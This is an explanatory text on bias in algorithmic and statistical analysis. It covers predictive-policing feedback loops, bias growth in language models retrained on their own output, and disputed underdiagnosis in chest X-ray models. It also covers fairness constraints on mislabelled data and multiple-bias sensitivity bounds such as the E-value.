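If the software already chooses destinations at random with known probabilities, the force can use the records from every visit by dividing each district's count by the probability of a visit there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, 90% of patrols go to district 1 and the rest to district 2, and 100 patrols find nine incidents in district 1 and one in district 2. The weighted counts are then equal, at 9/0.9 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

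Ensign and colleagues use a version that instead discards 90% of the records from district 1 and 10% of those from district 2. They tested it in urn simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland. Of the two districts with the most incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but a system using only patrol discoveries moved towards sending it every patrol. With the correction, its share settled near the correct figure. The method requires every district to have some chance of a visit, and it assumes that visiting officers discover crime at the true rate.

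The third factor, the growth in the patrol ratio, could have causes other than the software, such as a new police station. A *staggered introduction* helps rule these out. Several police forces adopt the software on randomly chosen dates, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. If the record ratio rises from 2.4 to 6.8 in forces that have adopted the software, and from 2.4 to 3 in those still waiting, the software has multiplied the ratio by about 2.3.

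Part of that increase may be a jump on the first day, when the software replaces the old way of allocating patrols. This jump cannot be feedback, because the software has not yet received any new records. To isolate feedback, some forces could use a version that never receives new records.

A trial in Los Angeles illustrates a difficulty with shorter comparisons. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol's founders found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. The trial compared days when the software was used with days when the analysts chose. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial did not examine how concentrated patrols become after long use. If both methods drew on the same growing set of records, feedback from one method's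 days would also have influenced the other's choices.

Random variation can also reveal feedback that changes the outcome itself. Barocas and colleagues describe studies that used the near-random assignment of bail judges to show that detaining defendants before trial makes a conviction more likely. If a court detained people because of a risk prediction, their convictions could seem to confirm the prediction.

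### Does feedback always amplify a gap?

Patrols can reduce a gap in records if they deter crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction where PredPol selected 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol on each shift. On 20 November 2019, the system added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it predicted, which changed the squares it sent to the police. It kept selecting squares the old way in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers received with squares of similar predicted risk that they did not.

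Recommending a square to the police reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, where the average was 9.3. It also increased calls about gunfire by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly doubling them. The software used both kinds of record, so the fall in serious crime would lower a square's future risk score while the extra calls would raise it. The direction of feedback therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so these are the effects of recommending a square, not of a known amount of patrolling.

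A feedback loop that reduces one gap may widen another. In the selected squares and those around them, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell but arrests of Black people did not, so the racial gap in arrests widened while crime fell.

The choice of data can also weaken the loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used data on types of crime whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. Arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop in this experiment, because its 20,000 hot spot patrols led to only four, according to Akpinar and colleagues. They also report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones.

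A feedback loop may concentrate patrols outside minority neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight settings, with 20 runs of each. They compared PredPol with simpler methods that map where past crimes were densest. Feedback occurred with both approaches, and in some settings it increased the share of officers in White neighbourhoods.

The results also fit the urn model's prediction about memory. In five of the eight settings, the racial gap in police shares changed fastest under the method that used only one month of data, and in four it changed slowest under a similar method that used a full year. But the simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so it cannot measure any bias already in them.

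### Models trained on their own output

Language models can create a similar loop when the text they write becomes training data for later models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the growth of bias depends on whether a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of the people cooking in a set of captioned photographs are women. A model that samples would write "woman" in about 60% of new captions, leaving the proportion unchanged. A model that always chose the more likely word would write "woman" every time, much like a rule that sends every patrol to the district with the most records.

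*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites studies in which repeated retraining on synthetic data amplified social and preference biases. Results from other recent experiments are more mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, five times in all. After each round, they measured how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions.

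| | Score when biographies began with human text | Score when the model wrote from three examples |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Round 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Round 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Round 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Round 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| Round 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The score before any of this training was 10.3, so the human biographies had already widened the gap. In the second column, the gap grew and then almost returned to its starting point. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general four-option multiple-choice test fell to about the level of guessing. A shrinking gap may therefore mean only that a model has become worse for everyone.

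Proskurina and colleagues ran two comparisons that help isolate feedback. In one, they trained the model repeatedly on human text alone, to measure the effect of extra training. In the other, they started from the base model each round, so only the synthetic text could carry bias forward. With these restarts, the gap still reached 17.9 and 18.9 in the final round under the two writing methods, which suggests that altered data are enough to widen it. But the experiment used one small model, and the scores often moved by two points or more between rounds, so exactly how the gap changed from round to round is uncertain.

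A feedback loop may also move data towards a fixed level of bias. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed three generations of data from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and reports a level of gender bias that did not depend on the bias of the initial examples. If a loop does move data towards such a level, data that started above it would become less biased with each generation.

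## What goes wrong when an AI system's performance gap is blamed on the wrong bias?

When a model makes more mistakes for one group than for another, its developers can gather more data on that group, correct its labels, give it a separate decision threshold or restrict what the model learns. Each repair suits particular causes, and the wrong one can leave the gap in place or make the model worse. A dispute over chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to tell which repair a model needs.

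### More missed illness in under-served groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. The X-rays came from hospitals in Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). The networks received only the images. One label they learned to predict was "no finding", meaning that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a network gave this label to patients whose records listed a disease.

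In the Boston data, the only collection with information on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the data from the National Institutes of Health, the rate was instead highest among men and people over 80. However, the institutes' hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and few of its patients were over 80.

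The groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, in which a network flags a healthy person as ill. Networks that were simply less reliable for under-served groups should have made more mistakes of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively calling under-served patients healthy. They also suggested that the networks were amplifying a bias of doctors, who underdiagnose some of the same groups. Software had extracted the labels from clinical records, so a disease that a doctor overlooked could be missing from the labels too.

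### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not establish this, because at least three differences between the groups were probably mixed. *Population shift* means the groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age. *Prevalence shift* means diseases are more common in some groups than in others. *Annotation shift* is measurement bias in the labels, as would happen if doctors overlooked a disease more often in Black patients.

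In CheXpert, for example, the "no finding" label applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one decision threshold for all patients. Bernhardt and colleagues expected a single threshold to produce unequal errors in groups that differ so much, even without mislabelling.

In this invented example, X-rays are clear, ambiguous or abnormal. At any age, 60% of healthy people have clear X-rays, 30% have ambiguous ones and 10% have abnormal ones. For ill people, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. Only 20% of the older patients are healthy, compared with 60% of the younger ones. If a model can tell a patient's age from the image, it should estimate a 20% chance that an older patient with an ambiguous X-ray is healthy, and a 60% chance for a younger patient. Suppose it reports "no finding" whenever this chance is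 at least 40%.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 20% | 60% |
| Ill patients called healthy | 10% | 40% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 40% | 10% |
| Ill people among those called healthy | 40% | 23% |

Every label is correct and the model makes the best use of the evidence, yet it misses more illness in younger patients and gives them fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. They also found, much as in the last row, that a "no finding" result was wrong less often for younger people. If the model could not tell patients' ages, it would treat all ambiguous X-rays alike, and its error rates would be the same in both groups.

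A separate threshold of 70% for younger patients would lower their rate of missed illness to 10% but raise their false alarm rate to 40%. Among 1,000 younger patients, the model would miss 120 fewer illnesses and raise 180 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing an illness is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

### A test that shares the training data's errors

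Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that annotation shift could also make a fair model look biased or a biased model look fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test data, so any systematic errors in the labels would be in both.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 500 of whom are ill. The labels are right for group 1 but list 100 of group 2's ill patients as healthy. One model always identifies correctly which patients are ill, while another reproduces the labels exactly.

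| Model | Mistakes in group 2, judged by the truth | Mistakes in group 2, judged by the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | None | Calls 100 of 600 "healthy" patients ill |
| Reproduces the labels | Calls 100 of 500 ill patients healthy | None |

Neither model makes any mistakes in group 1. Measured against the labels, only the accurate model appears to have a performance gap between the groups. A developer who tried to remove that apparent gap would end up with a model that classifies 100 ill people as healthy.

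Test labels that miss illness make the accurate model seem to raise too many false alarms in group 2, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms and more missed illness in under-served groups. Such labels are therefore unlikely to have produced their result, and may even have hidden some underdiagnosis. A difference in prevalence explains the pattern more easily.

Bernhardt and colleagues also noted that the labelling software made many random errors. When researchers compared its "no finding" labels with those of radiologists, it scored only 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors of this size are especially concerning for small groups.

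### The original authors' position

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued in a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that researchers must account for confounders before they attribute a gap to group membership. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a single reply to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* in 2022.

They had already addressed several of the objections in their original paper. They acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and called for audits of the labelling software in different groups. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease rates differ. If a model misses more illness in Black patients because a disease is rarer among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage.

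Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also considered separate thresholds and saw several flaws in them. A threshold is hard to set accurately for a small group, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, so people may describe their race differently at different times. Making both error rates equal can even require developers to deliberately worsen a model for one group, which may not be ethical.

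The two sides were partly answering different questions. A model that misses more illness in one group can harm its members whatever the reason, and Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the consequences might be equally serious. But the claim that the networks amplified doctors' bias depends on the cause, which the 2021 experiment could not establish.

### Later evidence on chest X-rays

If a shared threshold causes the gap, the model should still rank patients equally well within each group. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and it is the same for both groups in the example of older and younger patients.

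*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups in 117 chest X-ray models. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC within the Boston or Stanford data. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 models in the Boston data and 54 in the Stanford data. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 in Stanford.

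Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models detected a median of 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false alarm rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. This matches the pattern in the 2021 study, although racial differences in detection were not statistically significant within either hospital.

The study also tested a repair that would make sense if the gap came from a shortage of images from minority patients. The researchers pretrained some of the image-processing networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. The median gap in false alarms was 9.6 points with this pretraining and 9.3 points for a network with random weights, so a hospital that paid for the pretraining would not have narrowed the gap. The final classifiers still learned from the usual unbalanced data, so this result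 does not rule out every benefit of balancing.

Some of the results support the warning about confounders. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from different hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC because the hospitals had different racial mixes. Insurance groups differed greatly in age, and comparing them within age bands reduced the number of models with a significant gap in false alarms from 116 to 18, though the smaller groups also made real gaps harder to detect.

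These findings make the threshold a likely cause, but they do not prove that the models rank every group equally well. In the Boston data, the typical racial difference in AUROC was 6.0 points, but only differences above about 8.2 points would be significant. Annotation shift also remains possible, because most of the labels came from written reports, and a model that had learned to reproduce biased labels would rank patients very well when judged by those same labels.

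*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used better test labels to study CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their reports without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays with reference labels from radiologists, the model's rate of missed disease varied more between groups than that of three other radiologists. In a separate test, radiologists guessed patients' race from X-rays only slightly better than chance, so they would have had difficulty labelling images differently by race. This makes biased test labels a less likely explanation for the gaps, but the researchers again used one threshold for all groups.

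*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed about CheXpert images at similar rates across groups, and infers that label noise was probably not a major cause of the performance gaps. However, radiologists who agree can all be making the same mistake. The study also found a racial gap of 8.7 in AUPRC, which is higher for groups where a disease is more common, even if the model ranks patients equally well in each group. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients, so part of that gap could reflect prevalence. Prevalence is unlikely to explain every disparity, because *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used an error rate that does not depend on prevalence and still found worse results for under-represented age and sex groups.

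### Label errors and recognisable groups

Researchers can measure the harm from mislabelling directly by adding errors to good labels and keeping a clean test set. Jones and Glocker describe one such experiment, which used 11 pairings of a medical image collection with a characteristic such as age, sex, race or skin type. For each pairing, the experimenters relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the original labels.

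The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a model could recognise the group from the image, which Jones and Glocker call *subgroup separability*. They measured it by the AUROC of a model trained to identify the group, which ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in the Boston X-rays. Where the AUROC was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As separability rose, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

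The reason is that a model's prediction for an image x is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, group) × P(group | x).

Suppose the same X-ray finding clearly shows a disease in two groups of equal size. The training labels are correct for one group but list a quarter of these cases in the other as healthy. A model that cannot distinguish the groups would give everyone with this finding an 87.5% chance of disease. A model that can distinguish them would give 100% in the first group and 75% in the second, so with a threshold of 80% it would miss all of these cases in the mislabelled group.

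Every characteristic that Jones and Glocker tested on chest X-rays had a separability above 0.9. Mislabelling is therefore a serious risk for X-ray models, although the experiment does not show how many of the real labels are wrong.

### Gaps to expect from the best possible model

A performance gap can exist even when a model is the best possible given the available information. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which gaps to expect under different causal structures. Here, a variable "explains" a gap if the gap disappears once both groups have the same distribution of that variable.

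| Structure | What differs between the groups | What explains the best model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Characteristics, but not the risk for people with the same characteristics | Characteristics |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same characteristics | Predicted risk, if the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not what cases look like | The outcome, if the model does not use group membership; otherwise predicted risk |
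| Presentation shift | What cases look like | Predicted risk, if the model uses group membership |

None of these structures guarantees equal performance. For example, suppose 10% of young people and 70% of old people have a disease in both groups. The most accurate model that uses only age predicts that young people are healthy and old people are ill, which is right for 90% of the young and 70% of the old. If group 1 is 80% young and group 2 is 20% young, the model's accuracy is 86% in group 1 and 74% in group 2.

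To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population to resemble one group, then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. In the example, weighting the population to be 20% young gives an accuracy of 74%, the same as in group 2, so age explains the gap. If the model had been right for only 68% of group 2, the other 6 points would need another explanation, such as worse labels.

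If a model uses only the recorded characteristics, this comparison also tests whether group membership and the outcome are independent given those characteristics. Pfohl and colleagues applied it to US census data, where race added little to predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000 but more to predictions of who had public health insurance. In the insurance predictions, differences in recorded characteristics generally did not explain the performance gaps.

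A model that fits the data badly can pass the test, because weighting by age does not reveal that a better model was possible. The test is also much less useful when people's characteristics reveal their group, as chest X-rays do. Matching people on those characteristics then also matches them on group, so the characteristics seem to explain the gap whatever caused it.

The test can also fail because of selection. Suppose 40% of people with certain characteristics are ill in both groups, but in group 2, ill people are only half as likely as healthy people to enter the data. The data will then show a risk of 25% in group 2, and a model that uses group membership will predict the same. The model will appear perfectly accurate in every test on those data, although the true risk is 40%. If entry depended only on group membership and recorded characteristics, the best model's predictions would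 remain correct for the whole population.

### Remedies and the causes they suit

| Cause of the gap | Remedy that can work | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ in age or prevalence | Reweighting, resampling or separate thresholds | Replacing labels that were already correct |
| Labels are worse for one group | Relabelling, or a fairness constraint under strict conditions | Setting thresholds by the faulty labels |
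| Positive cases from one group are missing | Reweighting, if the rate of loss is known | Testing only on the same incomplete data |
| A link between group and outcome exists only in the training data | Removing information about the group | Judging the result on data with the same link |

*Fair representation learning* aims to remove information about the group. A model first converts each input into a set of numbers that should not reveal the person's group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that this cannot improve predictions when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

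The proof compares two goals. The method is *effective* if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used. An ideal ordinary model uses such information only if it helps predict the label in the training data. The method is *harmless* if the removed information would not have helped predict the label in the test data. When both datasets have the same distribution, information that helps in the training data also helps in the test data, so the method cannot be both effective and harmless.

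The result assumes unlimited data and an ideally trained model, and it concerns only predictive performance, not other reasons for hiding group membership. It explains why studies that split one dataset at random have found no consistent benefit from these methods, but it does not show that they are useless when a model moves to new data. In the example of the mislabelled X-rays, a model that could not recognise the group would detect more real disease but score worse when tested against the faulty labels.

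### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

Bernhardt and colleagues considered relabelling the most effective remedy for annotation shift, and possibly the only one. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe an exception using *equal opportunity*, a constraint that requires a model to accept the same share of positive cases in each group. Under certain conditions, the most accurate model that meets this constraint on biased data is also the best model for the true data.

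A hypothetical employer has 3,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The best available rule would accept half of each group and be wrong about 10% of the applicants it accepts and 10% of those it rejects, so half of each group is qualified. However, managers have wrongly marked a random 60% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

Of the 500 people in B whom the best rule would accept, 450 are qualified, but the managers marked only 180 as qualified. The other 320 appear unqualified, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in B.

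The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity. It accepts 90% of the people marked as qualified in both groups, 1,350 of 1,500 in A and 180 of 200 in B, because the managers' errors were random among qualified people. To satisfy equal opportunity, a model that rejected everyone in B would also have to reject everyone in A. Judged by the managers' marks, it would make 1,700 mistakes, compared with 640 for the best rule.

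For the general result, let r be group B's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's positive and negative cases that remain in the data, and ν the share of its remaining positive cases that someone has mislabelled as negative. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

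These inequalities ensure that neither rejecting everyone nor accepting everyone looks better than the best rule. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, they hold for any amount of such bias short of losing or mislabelling every case.

Similar remedies can fail on the same data. *Equalised odds* also requires a model to accept the same share of negative cases in each group. The best rule accepts 10% of the people marked as unqualified in A but 40% in B, so equalised odds would exclude it. Demographic parity, which requires equal overall acceptance rates, can exclude the best rule when positive cases are missing from B's data.

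One remedy is to reweight group B's positive cases until they are as common as group A's. This works if cases are only missing or only mislabelled, but it can fail if both happen. Suppose B has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified applicants, and a quarter of A's applicants are also qualified. If 400 of B's unqualified applicants are missing from the data and managers mark 100 of the qualified ones as unqualified, the data contain 400 people from B, 100 of them labelled qualified. That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label. With slightly more mislabelling, ordinary training would reject everyone in B.

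### The cost of the wrong diagnosis

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule has the same acceptance rate and error rate in both groups, with its errors spread evenly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends their result to other data distributions, but the best model must still satisfy the fairness constraint.

If the groups really do differ, the constraint can do harm. In the hiring example, the managers marked 50% of A and 20% of B as qualified. Suppose instead that their marks were all correct, perhaps because people in B had less access to training. The best rule would then accept only 12.5% of B, again with an error rate of 10%. It would accept 90% of the qualified people in A but only about 56% of those in B, which violates equal opportunity.

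The most accurate way to satisfy the constraint would be to reject about 506 more qualified people in A. The table counts true mistakes among all 4,000 applicants:

| Reason for the low share in B | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Managers mislabelled 60% of B's qualified applicants | 800 | 400 |
| Fewer people in B are qualified | 400 | 850 |

The share of people marked as qualified in each group is the same in both rows, but the constraint halves the mistakes in one case and more than doubles them in the other. In the second case it doesn't help anyone in B, because it achieves equality only by treating A worse. Researchers call this *levelling down*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

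## What can be concluded when several biases remain at once?

Researchers often suspect biases that they cannot remove. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how far such biases could have distorted a result, but checking one bias at a time can mislead. Suppose a study finds that a disease is twice as common in one group as in another, and measurement error, selection and confounding could each have inflated this ratio by a factor of up to 1.3. Dividing 2 by 1.3 leaves about 1.5, so no single bias could explain the whole difference. But the three factors multiply to about 2.2, so together the biases could produce a ratio of 2 even if the true rates were equal.

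Checking for each bias separately can also exaggerate the problem, because biases can cancel each other out. An analyst who corrected only one of them could make an accurate figure inaccurate.

### A bound on the total distortion

Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, give an upper limit on the joint effect of all three biases. It applies to a risk ratio, the risk of an outcome among people exposed to a suspected cause divided by the risk among everyone else:

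recorded ratio / true ratio ≤ measurement factor × selection factor × confounding factor.

The confounding factor depends on two numbers. Let a be how many times as common the confounder is among exposed people, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The factor is then

g(a, b) = ab / (a + b − 1).

The formula describes a worst case. Suppose the exposure has no effect, but every exposed person has a trait that multiplies the risk by b, and only a fraction 1/a of the unexposed have it. With a = 2 and b = 3, the exposed have three times the baseline risk and the unexposed average twice the baseline, so the risk ratio is 1.5. If either number is 1, the factor is 1 and there is no confounding. The factor is never larger than the smaller of the two numbers.

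The selection factor is the product of two terms of the same form, one for exposed people and one for unexposed people. Each term combines a measure of how strongly some characteristic affects the outcome with a measure of how unevenly that characteristic is spread between people inside and outside the study. The measurement factor is the larger of two ratios comparing the exposed with the unexposed, one for detection rates and one for false-positive rates. On the health register, for example, detection rates of 25% and 50% give a factor of 2.

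Smith and colleagues assume only that some set of hidden variables, if measured, would account for the confounding and selection. They do not need to know how many of these variables there are or how they are distributed.

### HIV and child wasting

Smith and colleagues' main example is Omoni and colleagues' study of children in Zimbabwe. At age two, the odds of wasting (a very low weight for length) were 6.75 times as high among children infected with HIV before birth as among unexposed children (confidence interval 2.79 to 16.31). Because wasting is rare, Smith and colleagues treat this odds ratio as a risk ratio.

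The children's mothers had joined a vitamin trial when they gave birth. Families short of food may have been more eager to join, and their children were probably at greater risk of wasting. Smith and colleagues assumed that severe food insecurity tripled this risk and, among mothers with HIV, was twice as common inside the trial as outside it. These assumptions give a selection factor of g(3, 2) = 1.5.

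The original study did not adjust for confounders such as marital status and number of children. Smith and colleagues assumed that being an unmarried mother of several children was 2.3 times as common in one group as in the other, and that it multiplied the child's risk by 2.5. The confounding factor is then g(2.3, 2.5) = 1.51, and the joint bound is 1.5 × 1.51 = 2.27.

Dividing by this bound reduces the estimate from 6.75 to 2.97 and the lower confidence limit from 2.79 to 1.23. If the assumed values are right, these two biases could not explain the association, even at the lower limit.

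The result assumes that wasting was more common among participants than non-participants, among mothers both with and without HIV. This assumption removes the second term of the selection factor. Without it, equally strong selection among mothers without HIV would multiply the joint bound by another 1.5, raising it to 3.4. The lower limit would then fall to 0.82, which is compatible with HIV having no effect.

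The figure of 2.3 comes from assumed shares of 7% and 3%. Smith and colleagues assign the 7% to women without HIV, but their formula requires assigning it to women with HIV. That also fits their statement that married women and first-time mothers were less likely to have HIV.

### The order of correction

Smith and colleagues compare biases to layers that an analyst should remove in reverse order, starting with the last to arise. Confounding usually arises first because it exists in the population before any study begins. If researchers recruit people and then measure their health, measurement error arises last, so the analyst should correct it first.

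Other studies recruit people according to an existing diagnosis. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed half of them and no healthy people. A study then recruits all 100 diagnosed people and a random 100 of the 900 undiagnosed. Selection happened after diagnosis, so the analyst should correct for selection first. Counting each undiagnosed participant nine times restores the population's diagnosis rate of 10%, and dividing that by the detection rate of 50% gives the true disease rate of 20%.

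An analyst who corrected for the measurement error first would wrongly conclude that all the participants are ill, because half of them have a diagnosis and dividing that 50% by the 50% detection rate gives 100%. The 50% detection rate holds in the population but not among the participants. Only about 11 of the 100 undiagnosed participants are ill, so doctors have diagnosed about 90% of the ill people in the study.

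The bound is a product whichever bias came first, but the meaning of its parameters depends on the order. If selection came first, the measurement factor describes errors among participants. If measurement came first, it describes errors in the whole population, and the selection factor describes how selection relates to the recorded outcome instead of the true one.

### The multi-bias E-value

Instead of proposing a value for each parameter, an analyst can ask how strong the biases would have to be to explain a result completely. For confounding alone, the *E-value* is the smallest number that, as the value of both a and b, could produce the recorded ratio when the true ratio is 1. Smith and colleagues extend this to several biases by giving every parameter the same value, x. With confounding and errors in the recorded outcome, a recorded ratio of 2 requires

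x × x² / (2x − 1) = x³ / (2x − 1) = 2,

which gives x = 1.68. The measurement factor is then 1.68 and the confounding factor is 1.19.

| Biases that could explain a recorded ratio of 2 | Value needed for every parameter |
|---|---|
| Confounding alone | 3.41 |
| Errors in the recorded outcome alone | 2 |
| Confounding and outcome errors | 1.68 |
| Confounding, outcome errors and selection | 1.46 |

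Several weaker biases may be easier to imagine than a single confounder with associations of 3.41. The last row has seven parameters because it assumes that selection can distort both the exposed and the unexposed groups.

The parameters are unlikely to be equal. If one is below the E-value, another must be above it. For example, if the measurement factor in the third row were only 1.2, both confounding parameters would have to be about 2.7. A low E-value doesn't establish that any bias exists. Analysts still need to know which associations are plausible in their setting.

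For the HIV study, where only selection and confounding were a concern, the E-value was 4.64 for the estimate and 2.73 for the lower confidence limit.

### Maximum factors are not shares

The selection and confounding factors in the HIV example are only upper limits under assumed values. Although they are almost equal, researchers cannot conclude that each bias caused half of the distortion in the observed difference. Selection might have had no effect, or the two biases might have worked in opposite directions.

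The true distortion can also be much smaller than its bound. Smith and colleagues examine a study by Ross and colleagues in which children whose mothers took vitamins around the time of conception had about half the odds of leukaemia (odds ratio 0.51, confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89). Mothers of children with leukaemia may remember vitamin use differently from other mothers. If 15% of the vitamin users among them fail to report it, compared with 10% among other mothers, the measurement factor is 1.59.

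Mothers who took vitamins may also have had healthier habits. Smith and colleagues used breastfeeding as a stand-in for such habits, with parameters of 2 and 1.22, which gives a confounding factor of 1.10. The joint bound is 1.75. Because the recorded ratio is below 1, they multiplied it by this bound, giving an estimate of 0.89 and an interval of 0.52–1.56. The vitamins might therefore have had no protective effect.

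The measurement factor of 1.59 would be close to the true distortion only if nearly all mothers took vitamins. If half of the mothers in both groups took them and none falsely reported taking them, the same rates of forgetting would change the odds ratio by a factor of only 1.11.

Even so, the bound can help researchers decide which data to collect next. With perfect records of vitamin use, the remaining confounding factor would raise the upper confidence limit from 0.89 to 0.98, which is still below 1. With perfect data on healthy habits but the same recall errors, the limit could rise to 1.42. Better vitamin records would therefore be more useful, if the assumed values are reasonable.

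The product bound applies to ratios, but many disparities are differences in percentage points. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) covers differences in risk, but only for confounding. If a confounder is 15 points more common in one group, it can distort the difference in risk by at most 15 points, and the distortion is that large only if the confounder completely determines the outcome. If the confounder raises the risk from 10% to 90%, the maximum is 0.15 × 80 = 12 points.

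### Confounding when the exposure is a group

Confounding has its usual meaning when the exposure is an infection or a vitamin, but if the "exposure" is race or sex, the analyst must first decide what the true ratio would compare.

For a descriptive question, such as how much more common a disease is in group 2, there is no confounding to correct, so the confounding factor drops out of the bound and the measurement and selection factors remain. If the question is about people of the same age and the data omit age, the analyst can use g(a, b) to bound the distortion, where a describes how the groups differ in age. The calculation is the same as for confounding, and it doesn't assume that age causes group membership, because it uses only how the hidden characteristic is distributed and how it relates to risk.

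Income needs more care because it may itself reflect historical bias, like the debts in the lending example. Treating income as a confounder would remove the effect of that bias from the comparison.

If the exposure is something people can change, such as the quality of clinics or the race stated in a file, confounding has its usual meaning.

Fawkes and colleagues also warn that group membership almost always affects who appears in a dataset, so a causal analysis of race or sex usually starts from a sample whose selection already depended partly on race or sex.

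### Probabilistic bias analysis

A bound gives the worst case but not how likely it is. In *probabilistic bias analysis*, researchers assign a probability distribution to each unknown bias parameter. A computer draws a value for each parameter, corrects the result, adds random error and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the corrected results form an interval.

Greenland (2005), in *Multiple-bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, argued for multiple-bias models because conventional intervals reflect only random error. Readers have to judge all other errors informally, and they often underestimate the remaining uncertainty when the intervals are narrow.

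Suppose an analyst of the health register considers every detection rate from 25% to 50% equally likely in each group. The ratio of the true rates is 2 × d₁/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the detection rates. Ignoring random error, the interval for this ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.4 if the detection rates are independent. If they are always equal, the ratio is exactly 2. If they always add up to 75%, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.9. An analyst therefore has to judge how the unknown quantities are related as well as how large they are.

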